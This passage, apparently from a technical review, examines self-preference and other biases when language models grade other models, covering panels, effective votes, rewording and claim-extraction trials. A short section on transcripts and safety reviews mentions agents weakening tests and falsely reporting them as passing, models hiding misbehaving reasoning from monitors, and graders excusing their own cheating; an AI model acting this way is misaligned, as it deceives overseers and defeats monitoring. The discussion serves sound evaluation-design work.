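Here θ is the candidate's ability, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the grader's severity, and τ_m is the difficulty of moving from score m − 1 to score m. The steps can differ in size, so going from 8 to 9 need not mean as much as going from 4 to 5. After fitting the model to all the grades, a developer ranks the candidates by θ instead of by their average scores.

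A single severity figure may not fully describe a grader. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of comments from a hate speech collection. The language models differed from human raters in severity, and also in how they used the scale and how they responded to the group a comment targeted. The equation above makes scores from different graders comparable, but it has no term for a grader that favours a particular candidate. Any favouritism that remains after barring own-family grades therefore goes into the estimates of ability and severity.

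### Similar models from other families

A grader may favour models that resemble it even when they come from different companies and have no known training link. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring how much two models' mistakes overlap.

Their measure, called CAPA, starts from the probabilities that two models assign to the options of a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the models pick the same option if each chooses according to its probabilities, averaged over questions. Expected agreement, c_exp, is the agreement of two unrelated models with the same accuracies, whose wrong answers fall evenly on the wrong options:

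c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (number of options − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. (If the number of options varies, the fraction uses an average over questions.) The similarity is then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If two models each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers, they would agree by chance on 0.49 + 0.09/9 = 0.50 of the questions. If they agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A similarity of zero means that they agree no more than unrelated models would. When both models are wrong but choose different answers, the question does not count as agreement.

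Goel and colleagues applied this to 9 graders and 39 candidates on 8,707 hard questions from MMLU-Pro. Each candidate answered every question twice, once with multiple-choice options and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the similarities and the true accuracies. The graders marked the free-form answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

All nine graders gave higher scores to candidates that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% to 41%. The researchers also found this pattern among similar models from different families.

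Accuracy explains part of the correlation, because a strong grader's mistakes tend to resemble those of other strong models. Controlling for the candidate's accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, which was still statistically significant for every grader. The control is imperfect because a model's multiple-choice accuracy only approximates how well it answers in its own words, and its similarity to a capable grader could reflect some of the ability that accuracy misses.

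The graders had no reference answer, so own-answer leakage, rather than taste, may explain why they scored similar models higher. If so, a verified reference should weaken the effect, but the study didn't test this. Its graders also date from 2024, and it only measured a correlation. Showing that similarity causes higher scores would require making a model less similar to the grader without making it worse.

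Separation by family may also become less useful as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Agreement between two companies' models is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that models can agree because they reason well independently, because they saw the same test questions in training, or because they inherited the same habits, so agreement alone does not show which of these happened.

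### Using a panel

A developer can combine several biased graders instead of looking for one neutral one. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) reported an early and influential test of this approach in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from separate families graded better than a single large model and cost less than a seventh as much. The panel also favoured its own members' outputs less than the large model favoured its own.

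A committee tested by Pombal and colleagues reduced strong self-preference. Its five graders, one of them GPT-5, each came from a different model family, and they decided each criterion by majority vote. On programming problems, the committee cut GPT-5's overestimation ratio from 20 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On the simple instructions of IFEval, most ratios also fell, but none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance.

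GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two graders from other companies had to agree with it for the committee to pass one of GPT-5's failures. Much of the remaining ratio must therefore come from mistakes the graders share. Pombal and colleagues found direct evidence of such mistakes. On tests that every candidate had failed, where any "yes" was an error, the five graders agreed with each other more than chance would predict.

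The committee also introduced a bias in the other direction. Gemma 3 27B had a nearly neutral ratio of 1.03 as its own grader, but 0.41 with the committee. Llama 4 Maverick went from 1.34 to 0.48. The paper counts both as reductions in self-preference, but 0.41 is much further from equal treatment than 1.03. This is probably because weaker programmers' failures are easier to spot, so a committee of good graders catches more of them than of GPT-5's failures.

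Pombal and colleagues attribute the committee's benefit mainly to accurate members and, to a lesser extent, to a mix of model families. The regression they cite doesn't support this. It covers 2,497 possible committees, but it predicts the average of the members' individual self-preference ratios rather than the ratio of the committee's vote. In that regression, more accurate members had higher ratios.

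### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of nine graders isn't worth nine opinions if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose that the errors of k graders each have variance σ² and that every pair of graders has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, while n independent graders would give σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

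n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated this for nine graders from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task, MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and a grader made an error when it disagreed with their most common label. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

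9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only 1/0.391 = 2.56 independent votes, and five graders were equivalent to 1.96. All nine graders were wrong on 51 of the items. With the same error rates but independent errors, the expected number would have been less than one.

Choosing graders from different families barely helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 on average for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined graders from different companies. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best grader from each of the seven families, the panel's worth fell to 1.93 votes, because the better graders tended to fail on the same items.

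These correlations also limit the benefit of using one grader for training and another for the final report. Two graders with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 1.44 independent votes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together are equivalent to only 1.25. The second grader will share many of the errors that a system has learned to exploit in the first.

Some of the correlation comes from the items rather than the graders. People also disagree about ambiguous sentences, and a grader that takes a defensible minority view counts as wrong. Even human graders would fall well short of full independence. Simulated panels of ten people, drawn from the human labels, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on this task and two similar ones. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes.

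*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) later confirmed that adding graders does little. The study gave 32 models the same three tasks and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The panel matched the full spread of human opinion as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. A third measure, of how varied the graders' departures from human opinion were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. This higher figure does not mean that the panel is more accurate, since graders can be wrong in many different ways.

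Choosing the members carefully may help more. For panels of five and seven, Li, Yu and Li started with the most accurate graders and replaced one or two with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less with those of the other members. This raised the variety measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They selected the panels and measured the gain on the same items, so the gain might be smaller on new questions.

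### When a panel beats its best member

Kohli's panel did not clearly beat its best member on any of four tasks. But in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a panel with about the same number of effective votes easily beat its best member. The graders checked whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as a colour or material. Seven models, each used with three different prompts, provided 21 graders for 12,726 products.

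| Task | Graders | Effective votes | Best single grader | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations (MNLI) | 9 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence relations (SNLI) | 9 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 9 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Checking product attributes | 21 | about 2.6 | 92.1% | 95.2% |

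A majority vote mainly improves on the average member. Whether it also beats the best member depends on how far that member is above the average. On MNLI, the nine graders averaged 67.5%. The panel scored 4.5 points above that average and the best grader 4.3 points above it, so the two were almost level. On the product task, the graders averaged 88.0%, and the panel scored 7.2 points above that, compared with 4.1 points for the best grader.

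The way the researchers made the answer key also favored the product panel. They generated each product text with an intended label and accepted that label without human review whenever the panel agreed with it, as it did for 88.9% of the products. From an expert's audit of 400 such cases, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the accepted labels were wrong, or about 2.1% of all products. The panel's answers were counted as correct in all of those cases, so its true accuracy was closer to 93.1%. If the best single grader gave the right label in half of them, its accuracy would stay at 92.1% and the panel's lead would shrink from three points to one.

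In this study, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, but each "family" was a single model with three prompts. The 0.53 therefore describes how much a model repeats its own mistakes when someone rewords the instructions. Adding prompts is thus a poor way to enlarge a panel. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

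The best single grader is also a demanding standard for a panel to meet, because a developer can identify that grader only with labelled examples. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. Verga and colleagues asked whether a panel could replace one large grader, which is the choice a developer without labelled examples faces. A developer with a few hundred of them can test the candidate graders and may well find one that does better than the panel.

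None of the accuracy figures in the table measures self-preference. If one of nine graders adds 0.9 points to its own work, the panel's average for that work rises by 0.1, however similar the graders' other errors are. A panel can therefore dilute one member's favouritism and still be worth only two votes on difficult questions. Averaging does nothing about a preference that all the members share, and two graders from the same family bring their family preference in twice. (In the four-family study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes.)

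More elaborate ways of counting the votes add little. Kohli compared the nine-grader panels with simulated panels whose graders had the same individual error patterns but erred independently. The simulated panels scored 94.0% on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for the real ones. Weighting each grader by its accuracy, or estimating its error patterns from the votes, closed at most 11% of this gap on any of the four tasks. A method that also used the correlations between graders closed 21% of the gap on one task but made the results worse on another.

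Unanimous votes are more reliable on some tasks than on others. The expert who audited the product labels found nothing to correct in 100 unanimous cases, but on MNLI, unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time. A developer who sends only split votes to human reviewers would miss those errors.

### What a separate grader costs

The best available grader is often related to one of the models being graded, and an unrelated model may be much less accurate. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on code, GPT-5's verdicts were right for 97% of all the programs it graded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 95%, so it would be a good substitute for grading GPT-5's programs. Qwen 3 235B showed no self-preference on code, but only 65% of its verdicts were right, mainly because it rejected correct programs. Replacing GPT-5 with Qwen would remove a bias of about 2.3 points but probably introduce a much larger error.

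Weaker graders may also be more biased towards candidates similar to themselves. In Goel and colleagues' study, similarity to the grader correlated more strongly with scores when the grader was small. After the control for accuracy, the correlation was 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B. Even if a small grader comes from a different developer than the candidates, it may favour similar candidates more than a larger grader would.

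Grading can cost more than the work it checks. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, 1,802 grading calls cost more than twice as much as the file conversions they assessed. A panel costs more than a single grader because every member has to read every response, although using cheaper models can offset this. The 21 product graders cost $22.83 per 1,000 products. Scarinci and colleagues recommend a panel of three models with three prompts each, which came within about a point of the full panel's accuracy at 9% of the cost.

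Access to an outside grader can also end without warning. Rein and colleagues wanted to repeat their scoring with the panel whose agreement with clinicians was closest to that of their own panel, but the service they used had withdrawn one of the models in it. Once a grader is unavailable, nobody can score new candidates in the same way, and someone has to estimate how strict its replacement is. Developers can avoid this by using open-weight graders and keeping a copy.

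Confidentiality can also limit the choice of graders, because a clinic or law firm that may not send its records to another company's model can use only graders that run on its own machines. In the dental coaching study, DeShong and colleagues sent no patient data to the commercial graders and ran three open-weight graders locally. Only one of the three, Gemma-4-31B-it, was unrelated to every model under test and to the model that had written the training data, so a developer limited to the local graders would have had no second neutral grader.

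## Trials of limiting what the grader reads

Developers who can't find a good unrelated grader can change what the grader reads instead. Hiding clues to who wrote a response usually also removes some evidence of its quality, because both are in the same text. A grader needs the full response to follow an argument or notice a missing warning, but the full response also contains the wording, layout and habits that the grader may favour.

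### The whole response, without names

The mildest restriction is to show the grader the whole response in a new conversation, without the author's name, so the grader loses no evidence of quality. The new conversation avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues found when code appeared in the grader's own turn. But hiding the name removes very little of the self-preference that Ansari and colleagues measured, and the remaining clues to who wrote the response are in the response itself.

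Layout is the easiest of these to remove. *Judging the Judges* tested graders on pairs of responses with the same content, one in markdown with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. The bias score was the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five graders preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

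Putting every response in the same layout would therefore remove a strong preference that people mostly don't share. It should also reduce apparent self-preference in graders that write in markdown themselves, but the study didn't test this. Reformatting loses little in ordinary prose but more where the layout carries information, as in a table of doses.

Length is harder to equalise. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests cutting the longer response to the length of the shorter one plus 20%, but doesn't measure the effect. A 600-word answer compared with a 300-word one would lose its last 240 words, and the grader would probably detect the cut. *Judging the Judges* included 25 pairs of a complete response and a mechanically shortened copy, and its five graders preferred the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. Cutting could therefore replace a bonus for length with a penalty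 for an unfinished answer. Some graders also have no bias towards longer responses to correct. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, slightly preferred shorter ones.

### Changing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether small wording changes could stop graders from favouring their own answers. They used the 2,086 validation questions of QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on passages of around 4,200 words. Five models each chose an option and gave a short reason. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's, on questions where exactly one of the two was right. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order.

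The stronger models overrated their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave its own answers a win rate of 73%, compared with 66% when they were scored against the answer key. When a grader's own answer was wrong, its preference for that answer correlated at 0.63 with its tendency to identify the answer as its own.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't one of the graders, replaced two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms. It didn't change common function words or words from the question. The graders then became worse at recognizing their own answers, and they more often chose the rival's correct answer over their own wrong one. Four other graders showed the same pattern.

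| Grader | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong | After the synonym swap | Recognition of its own answers | After the synonym swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The gains were modest, and three of these graders still preferred their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Self-recognition doesn't explain the pattern well. Mistral improved the most, although it almost never identified its own answers and its recognition score barely changed. Swapping in synonyms also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so the result fits the familiarity explanation at least as well.

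A worse answer would also get fewer votes, so Mahbub and Feng checked whether the swap had lowered quality. They gave the same original and edited answers to graders that had written neither answer in the pair. The edits changed these graders' verdicts much less than those of graders judging their own answers. Mahbub and Feng also hired 30 people to make 2,500 comparisons between original and edited answers, and found no difference in quality. These checks make it unlikely that poorer writing caused most of the effect.

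The swap did not always make a grader more accurate overall, because it also cost the grader's correct answers some votes. If it reduces a grader's votes for its own answer by x when that answer is wrong and by y when it is right, accuracy changes by

(1 − Acc) × x − Acc × y,

where Acc is again the share of comparisons that the grader deserves to win. For DeepSeek-V3, Acc was 0.66, so each point lost on its correct answers cancelled nearly two points gained on its wrong ones. Its overall accuracy fell by 2.8%. Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.4%, and six of the nine graders improved at least slightly.

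The synonym swap may also have had less self-preference to remove than the raw figures suggest. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the set-up with other models' wrong answers as a baseline. Llama 4 Scout had favored its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of that were specific to its own answers. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the differences from the baseline were −6.5 and −7.6 points, so neither model had measurable self-preference to remove.

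Code gave similar results. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model restyle programs without changing their output on the tests, then compared each of two graders with six rival models. The graders became more accurate at judging their own failed programs in 8 of the 12 comparisons and stayed equally accurate in the other 4, though some comparisons seem to cover only a handful of problems.

The synonym test edited only the grader's own answer. A fair benchmark using this method would have to edit every candidate's answers, but Mahbub and Feng did not test the effect of editing both answers in a pair.

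### Why the preference came back

Mahbub and Feng tried to remove all differences in style by having the grader paraphrase its rival's answer in the grader's own style. Graders then recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more often, even though this change ought to have helped more than swapping in two synonyms.

Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the grader choosing the answer it agreed with when it had no difference in style to go on. The two answers in each pair had picked different options, and paraphrasing could not hide which option each answer had picked. The grader had picked one of those options itself when it answered the question, so it could also identify the answer with that option as its own because it would have given the same one.

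This is own-answer leakage, and it limits what rewording can achieve. Rewording can hide a familiar phrase, but the conclusion stays visible unless the answer changes. A verified reference answer deals with this part of the problem. Without one, the grader has to rely on its own beliefs, so removing them altogether wouldn't make sense. The story selections that Chae and colleagues used had no writing style and no correct answer, which may be why consistent self-preference disappeared there but came back here.

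Agreement explains why self-preference survived the paraphrasing, but it does not fully explain why self-preference grew. Paraphrasing could have caused some of the increase by making the rival's answer worse. The quality checks that Mahbub and Feng describe in detail cover the synonym swaps, but a full paraphrase is more likely to drop or blur a good reason.

Mahbub and Feng also put style and agreement in conflict by pairing the grader's chosen option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's option with a reason written by the grader. The three stronger graders became more willing to choose the rival's correct option, while the two weaker ones became less willing. Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong graders give their own writing more weight than their earlier choice. But strong models probably write better reasons, and a good reason for the right answer should convince a grader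 more easily.

### Rewriting both responses

A neutral model can rewrite both responses instead. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses to a general request in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". They measured bias with the same DBG score as before, using a panel of other models as the standard.

| Grader | Style after rewriting | DBG score before | DBG score after |
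|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The bias fell in all four cases but never reached zero. This is consistent with the paraphrasing result, because the answers in Mahbub and Feng's pairs always disagreed. Two responses to an open-ended request often give much the same advice, so removing their style leaves the grader with less to agree or disagree with.

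Part of the fall in the DBG score may reflect a smaller quality gap between responses rather than less bias. A rewriting model can improve a weak response so that it is closer in quality to a strong one. The panel would then split its votes more evenly, and a grader that mostly guesses would get a DBG score closer to zero without having changed.

Chen, Wang and colleagues checked whether rewriting had preserved the meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts before and after. The representations largely overlapped. This check would catch a change of subject but probably not a changed dose or a dropped "unless". A rewriting model might also correct a candidate's mistakes, so the grade would partly reflect the rewriter's work. If a developer wants to measure clarity or tone, rewriting also destroys the evidence.

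### Lists of claims

Grading by extracted claims removes more of the text. A model breaks the response into short factual statements, and a grader checks each one. If the grader never sees the original response, this hides the layout, the order and most of the wording. Many graders extract and check the claims in a single call, so they still see the whole response.

Extracting claims introduces errors. *MedScore* (2025) lists those that occur with medical answers, including claims that lose their conditions, claims with vague references ("this medicine"), claims that the response never made, and repeated claims that count more than once. *TriQua* (2026) points out that when a score measures only the share of claims that are correct, a response can also raise its score by making fewer claims.

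Which text the grader breaks up matters a good deal. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four designs on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers each. The grader always had the reference answer. For each of 200 questions, it saw one complete answer and one that covered only half of the reference, and had to label the half answer as partially supported.

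| What the grader breaks into claims | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Tokens per call, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate's answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 475 |
| Nothing (a rubric for the whole answer) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 410 |
| The reference answer | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 526 |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 701 |

Splitting the candidate's answer into claims was the worst design, because every claim in a half answer can be true. With this design, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the half answers as partial. Splitting the reference into points instead gives the grader a checklist, so it can see which points the answer leaves out.

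The checklist's advantage depends on what the label measures. Zhang built the half answers to be incomplete, which suits a checklist. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers were common misconceptions, claims from the candidate's answer worked slightly better than the checklist. They also worked better on 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard of completeness. Zhang didn't measure how claim extraction affects self-preference.

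*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 frontier models in which omissions caused about two-thirds of the weakest models' failures in long answers and over a quarter of the strongest models' failures. For clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a checklist drawn from the consultation transcript, because the reference notes were themselves incomplete. Without a written rubric, two frontier models' ratings of how important omissions were agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.177).

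A grader that is shown everything can still miss omissions. In *IatroBench* (2026), a structured evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 responses. A Gemini Flash grader, given the same responses and gold standard, scored 477 of them as having none. The structured evaluation may have been too strict, but the disagreement was almost entirely in one direction, with the Gemini grader scoring only one of 767 responses as more harmful than the structured evaluation did.

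### The answer with or without its reasoning

A grader that sees only the final answer has almost no style to favour, and also no explanation to be persuaded by.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how explanations affected 14 graders. The graders saw an image, sometimes a medical one, with a question about it and a candidate answer, either alone or with an explanation. They had no reference answer. On average, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation, 29.7% when there was a plain justification, and 28.6% when there was step-by-step reasoning. When a grader had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding an explanation led it to accept the same answer more than a third of the time.

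The explanations also helped correct answers, whose rejection rate fell from 23.3% to about 12%. Cai and colleagues separate leniency from skill with two quantities:

discriminability = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)
criterion = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A lower criterion means a more lenient grader. Plain explanations lowered the average criterion by 0.39 but didn't clearly change discriminability, the graders' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

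This is hard to see in average accuracy, which fell by less than two points in the experiment, where 96 of the 180 answers were wrong. If 80% of the answers had been right and the rejection rates had stayed the same, plain explanations would have raised accuracy from about 70% to 76%, even though the graders would have accepted more of the wrong answers. A response can also be written to sway the grader, and in this experiment persuasive arguments had about the same average effect as plain explanations.

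Two graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, so the effect isn't universal. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found a similar split between weak and strong graders for text. The table shows results for 500 general-knowledge questions, of which Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% correctly. (The shares follow from the published error rates.)

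| Grader | Wrong answers passed, answer only | Wrong answers passed, with reasoning | Right answers failed, answer only | Right answers failed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Reading the reasoning made the weak grader accept almost any answer. It helped Claude catch wrong answers, but Claude also failed 44% of the right ones. Claude's overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because most of the answers in this set were wrong. Good writing also swayed the strong graders. Every grader became more lenient when DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and reasoning.

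The graders seem to have marked the reasoning even though they were asked about the answer. Tu and colleagues added true but irrelevant facts, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same.

Authorship mattered little in this study. Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its own answers in the conversation where it had written them, and 61.7% in a new conversation that included the reasoning. Without the reasoning, it passed 53.7%. For these small graders, hiding the reasoning changed the pass rate more than moving to a new conversation did, unlike in Khullar and colleagues' tests on code.

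Answer-only grading does not reduce own-answer leakage, so it is safest with a verified answer key. With a key, however, grading may not require a model.

### A program instead of a grader

A program that compares two numbers or runs a set of tests does not favor any author's output. Its errors come from the answer key, the tests or the required answer format.

Exact checks can cover more than arithmetic. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) uses a program to check whether changing the facts named in a model's explanation of a denied request would get the request allowed. Three model graders rated the same explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings hardly separated good advice from bad (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether acting on the advice would work, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97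 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. A narrower question can thus make a grader reliable without hiding any text, but the developers needed the exact check to find out which graders had become reliable.

For open-ended responses, a program can only measure stand-ins for quality. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 small programs for each of five datasets. The programs scored responses by features such as structure or overlap with the question. The best programs, fewer than twenty, then voted on which response in each pair was better. Their votes agreed with the datasets' preference labels 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The programs for one dataset cost $7.21 to write, while GPT-4 labels for 20,000 pairs had cost about $364.

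The programs score each response separately, so they had no position bias, but they did have a formatting bias. Adding rich formatting to one of two equally good responses changed their verdict 23.1% of the time, more often than it changed the verdict of Qwen2.5-14B. After a coding agent removed the bonuses for lists and headings, verdicts changed only 13.7% of the time, but the formatted response's win rate rose from 48.9% to 53.3%.

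*Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tested an earlier version of the system, reports that biased responses won 23.7% less often with programs than with Qwen2.5-14B. In the later and somewhat different tests, biased responses won more often with the uncorrected programs, 39.8% of the time against 24.6%. Neither set of tests measured self-preference. A program can't recognise an author, but the model that wrote the program chose which features to reward, and those may well be features of the model's own writing.

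### Where a short extract is enough

A developer can hide more of a response from the grader when the grade depends less on how the response reaches its conclusion. To mark a numerical answer, a multiple-choice letter or a short fact, the grader needs only the final answer and an answer key. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a small GPT-5 model marked short answers about long documents against an answer key, and a human who audited 60 of the marks agreed with 59.

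Essays are at the opposite extreme. Their wording and structure are part of what the grader has to assess, so no extract can leave out the style and preserve the quality. Medical advice falls in between, because it contains facts that a grader can check separately, but its quality also depends on conditions, emphasis and what the writer left out.

Suppose a 70-year-old who takes the blood thinner apixaban asks what to take for a painful, swollen knee. A model writes 600 words under neat headings. It recommends acetaminophen with a daily limit, explains that ibuprofen is an option only for people who don't take blood thinners, and describes gentle exercises. It doesn't mention that the swelling could be bleeding into the joint, which needs prompt medical attention. Here is how a grader might score this answer at three levels of reading.

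| What the grader reads | Possible grade | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 words | Good, with one serious omission | The grader may miss the omission, or reward headings and phrasing like its own |
| Twelve extracted claims | 12 of 12 correct | The omission leaves no trace, and the ibuprofen claim may lose its condition |
| "Take acetaminophen" | Pass | The dose, the ibuprofen warning and the omission are all out of sight |

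The second reading can make grades too high or too low. If the extracted claim is only "ibuprofen relieves knee pain", one grader might accept it as generally true, while another might penalize the response for dangerous advice it never gave. A three-sentence reply with three true claims would also score 100%.

A checklist fixes the worst of this problem. For example, a physician might list five points that a safe answer needs, including a warning about bleeding. A response that covers four of them scores 80%. The grader still has to read the full response to find the points, so the developer should use a grader unrelated to the model being graded and can first convert the response to a plain layout. Grading only the final answer is useful here just as a quick test of whether the model picked the right drug.

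### Transcripts and safety reviews

Developers are tempted to shorten long agent transcripts because they pay for every token the grader reads. This is fine for some questions, such as whether an agent fixed a bug, because a program can test the final code. But judging whether the agent fixed the bug honestly requires seeing the steps, since it could have weakened the tests and then reported that they passed.

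A model's private reasoning can be the best evidence in a safety review. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes models whose reasoning shows that they are exploiting a flaw or manipulating data. A monitor that reads this reasoning can catch misbehaviour that it would miss if it read only the actions. The paper also warns that future models may learn to hide such reasoning.

A plausible explanation made most of Cai and colleagues' graders more lenient, and a reviewer that reads an agent's justification could be persuaded in the same way. One precaution is to review the transcript twice, once with only the actions and once with the reasoning included, and to send it to a person if either review finds a problem. This roughly doubles the cost of review and will raise more false alarms. Both reviews should come from a model unrelated to the agent. Mahbub and Feng warn that a model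 checking for its own cheating may let it pass, and a reviewer that reads the full transcript will also see every clue to which model wrote it.

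## Trials of correcting the grader or its scores

A developer who must keep the same grader and show it the whole response can still change how the grader reaches its verdict or adjust the scores afterwards. Both corrections need a standard. Using an answer key or human judgement can make the grades more accurate. Using the opinions of other graders may only make the grader more typical, and any bias they all share will remain.

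### Pairs of equal quality

Yang and colleagues built a measure of self-preference that needs no human labels, then used it to test a new grading prompt. Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every response from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two responses to a request counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. Each model then chose between its own response and an equal one from another model, with each pair shown in both orders.

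The measure is the share of these pairs in which a model picks its own response in both orders, minus a baseline. To calculate the baseline, the researchers take equal pairs written by two other models, designate one response in each pair as the target, and count how often the grader picks it in both orders.

Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of others and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, which gave it the largest bias towards itself, at 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias against itself, at −22.9 points.

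Capable graders were often biased. Thirteen of the 20 models passed a basic test, picking the better response in at least 80% of pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 points or more. Of those 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points and four favoured others by more than 8. The other three, DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear, were close to neutral. LongCat had both the highest accuracy on the test (87%) and the largest bias.

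The baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. They say that subtracting it removes general preferences for style or length. But each pair from two other models enters the baseline twice, once with each response as the target, so the baseline is simply half the share of verdicts that stay the same when the order changes. If that share, C, is the same for all pairs, and s is the share of consistent verdicts that go to the grader's own response, then

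bias = C × (s − ½).

The measure can therefore still mistake length bias for self-preference. A score near zero can also be misleading. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.1 points, but its baseline of 0.7% means it kept the same choice in only about 1.4% of pairs and otherwise chose by position.

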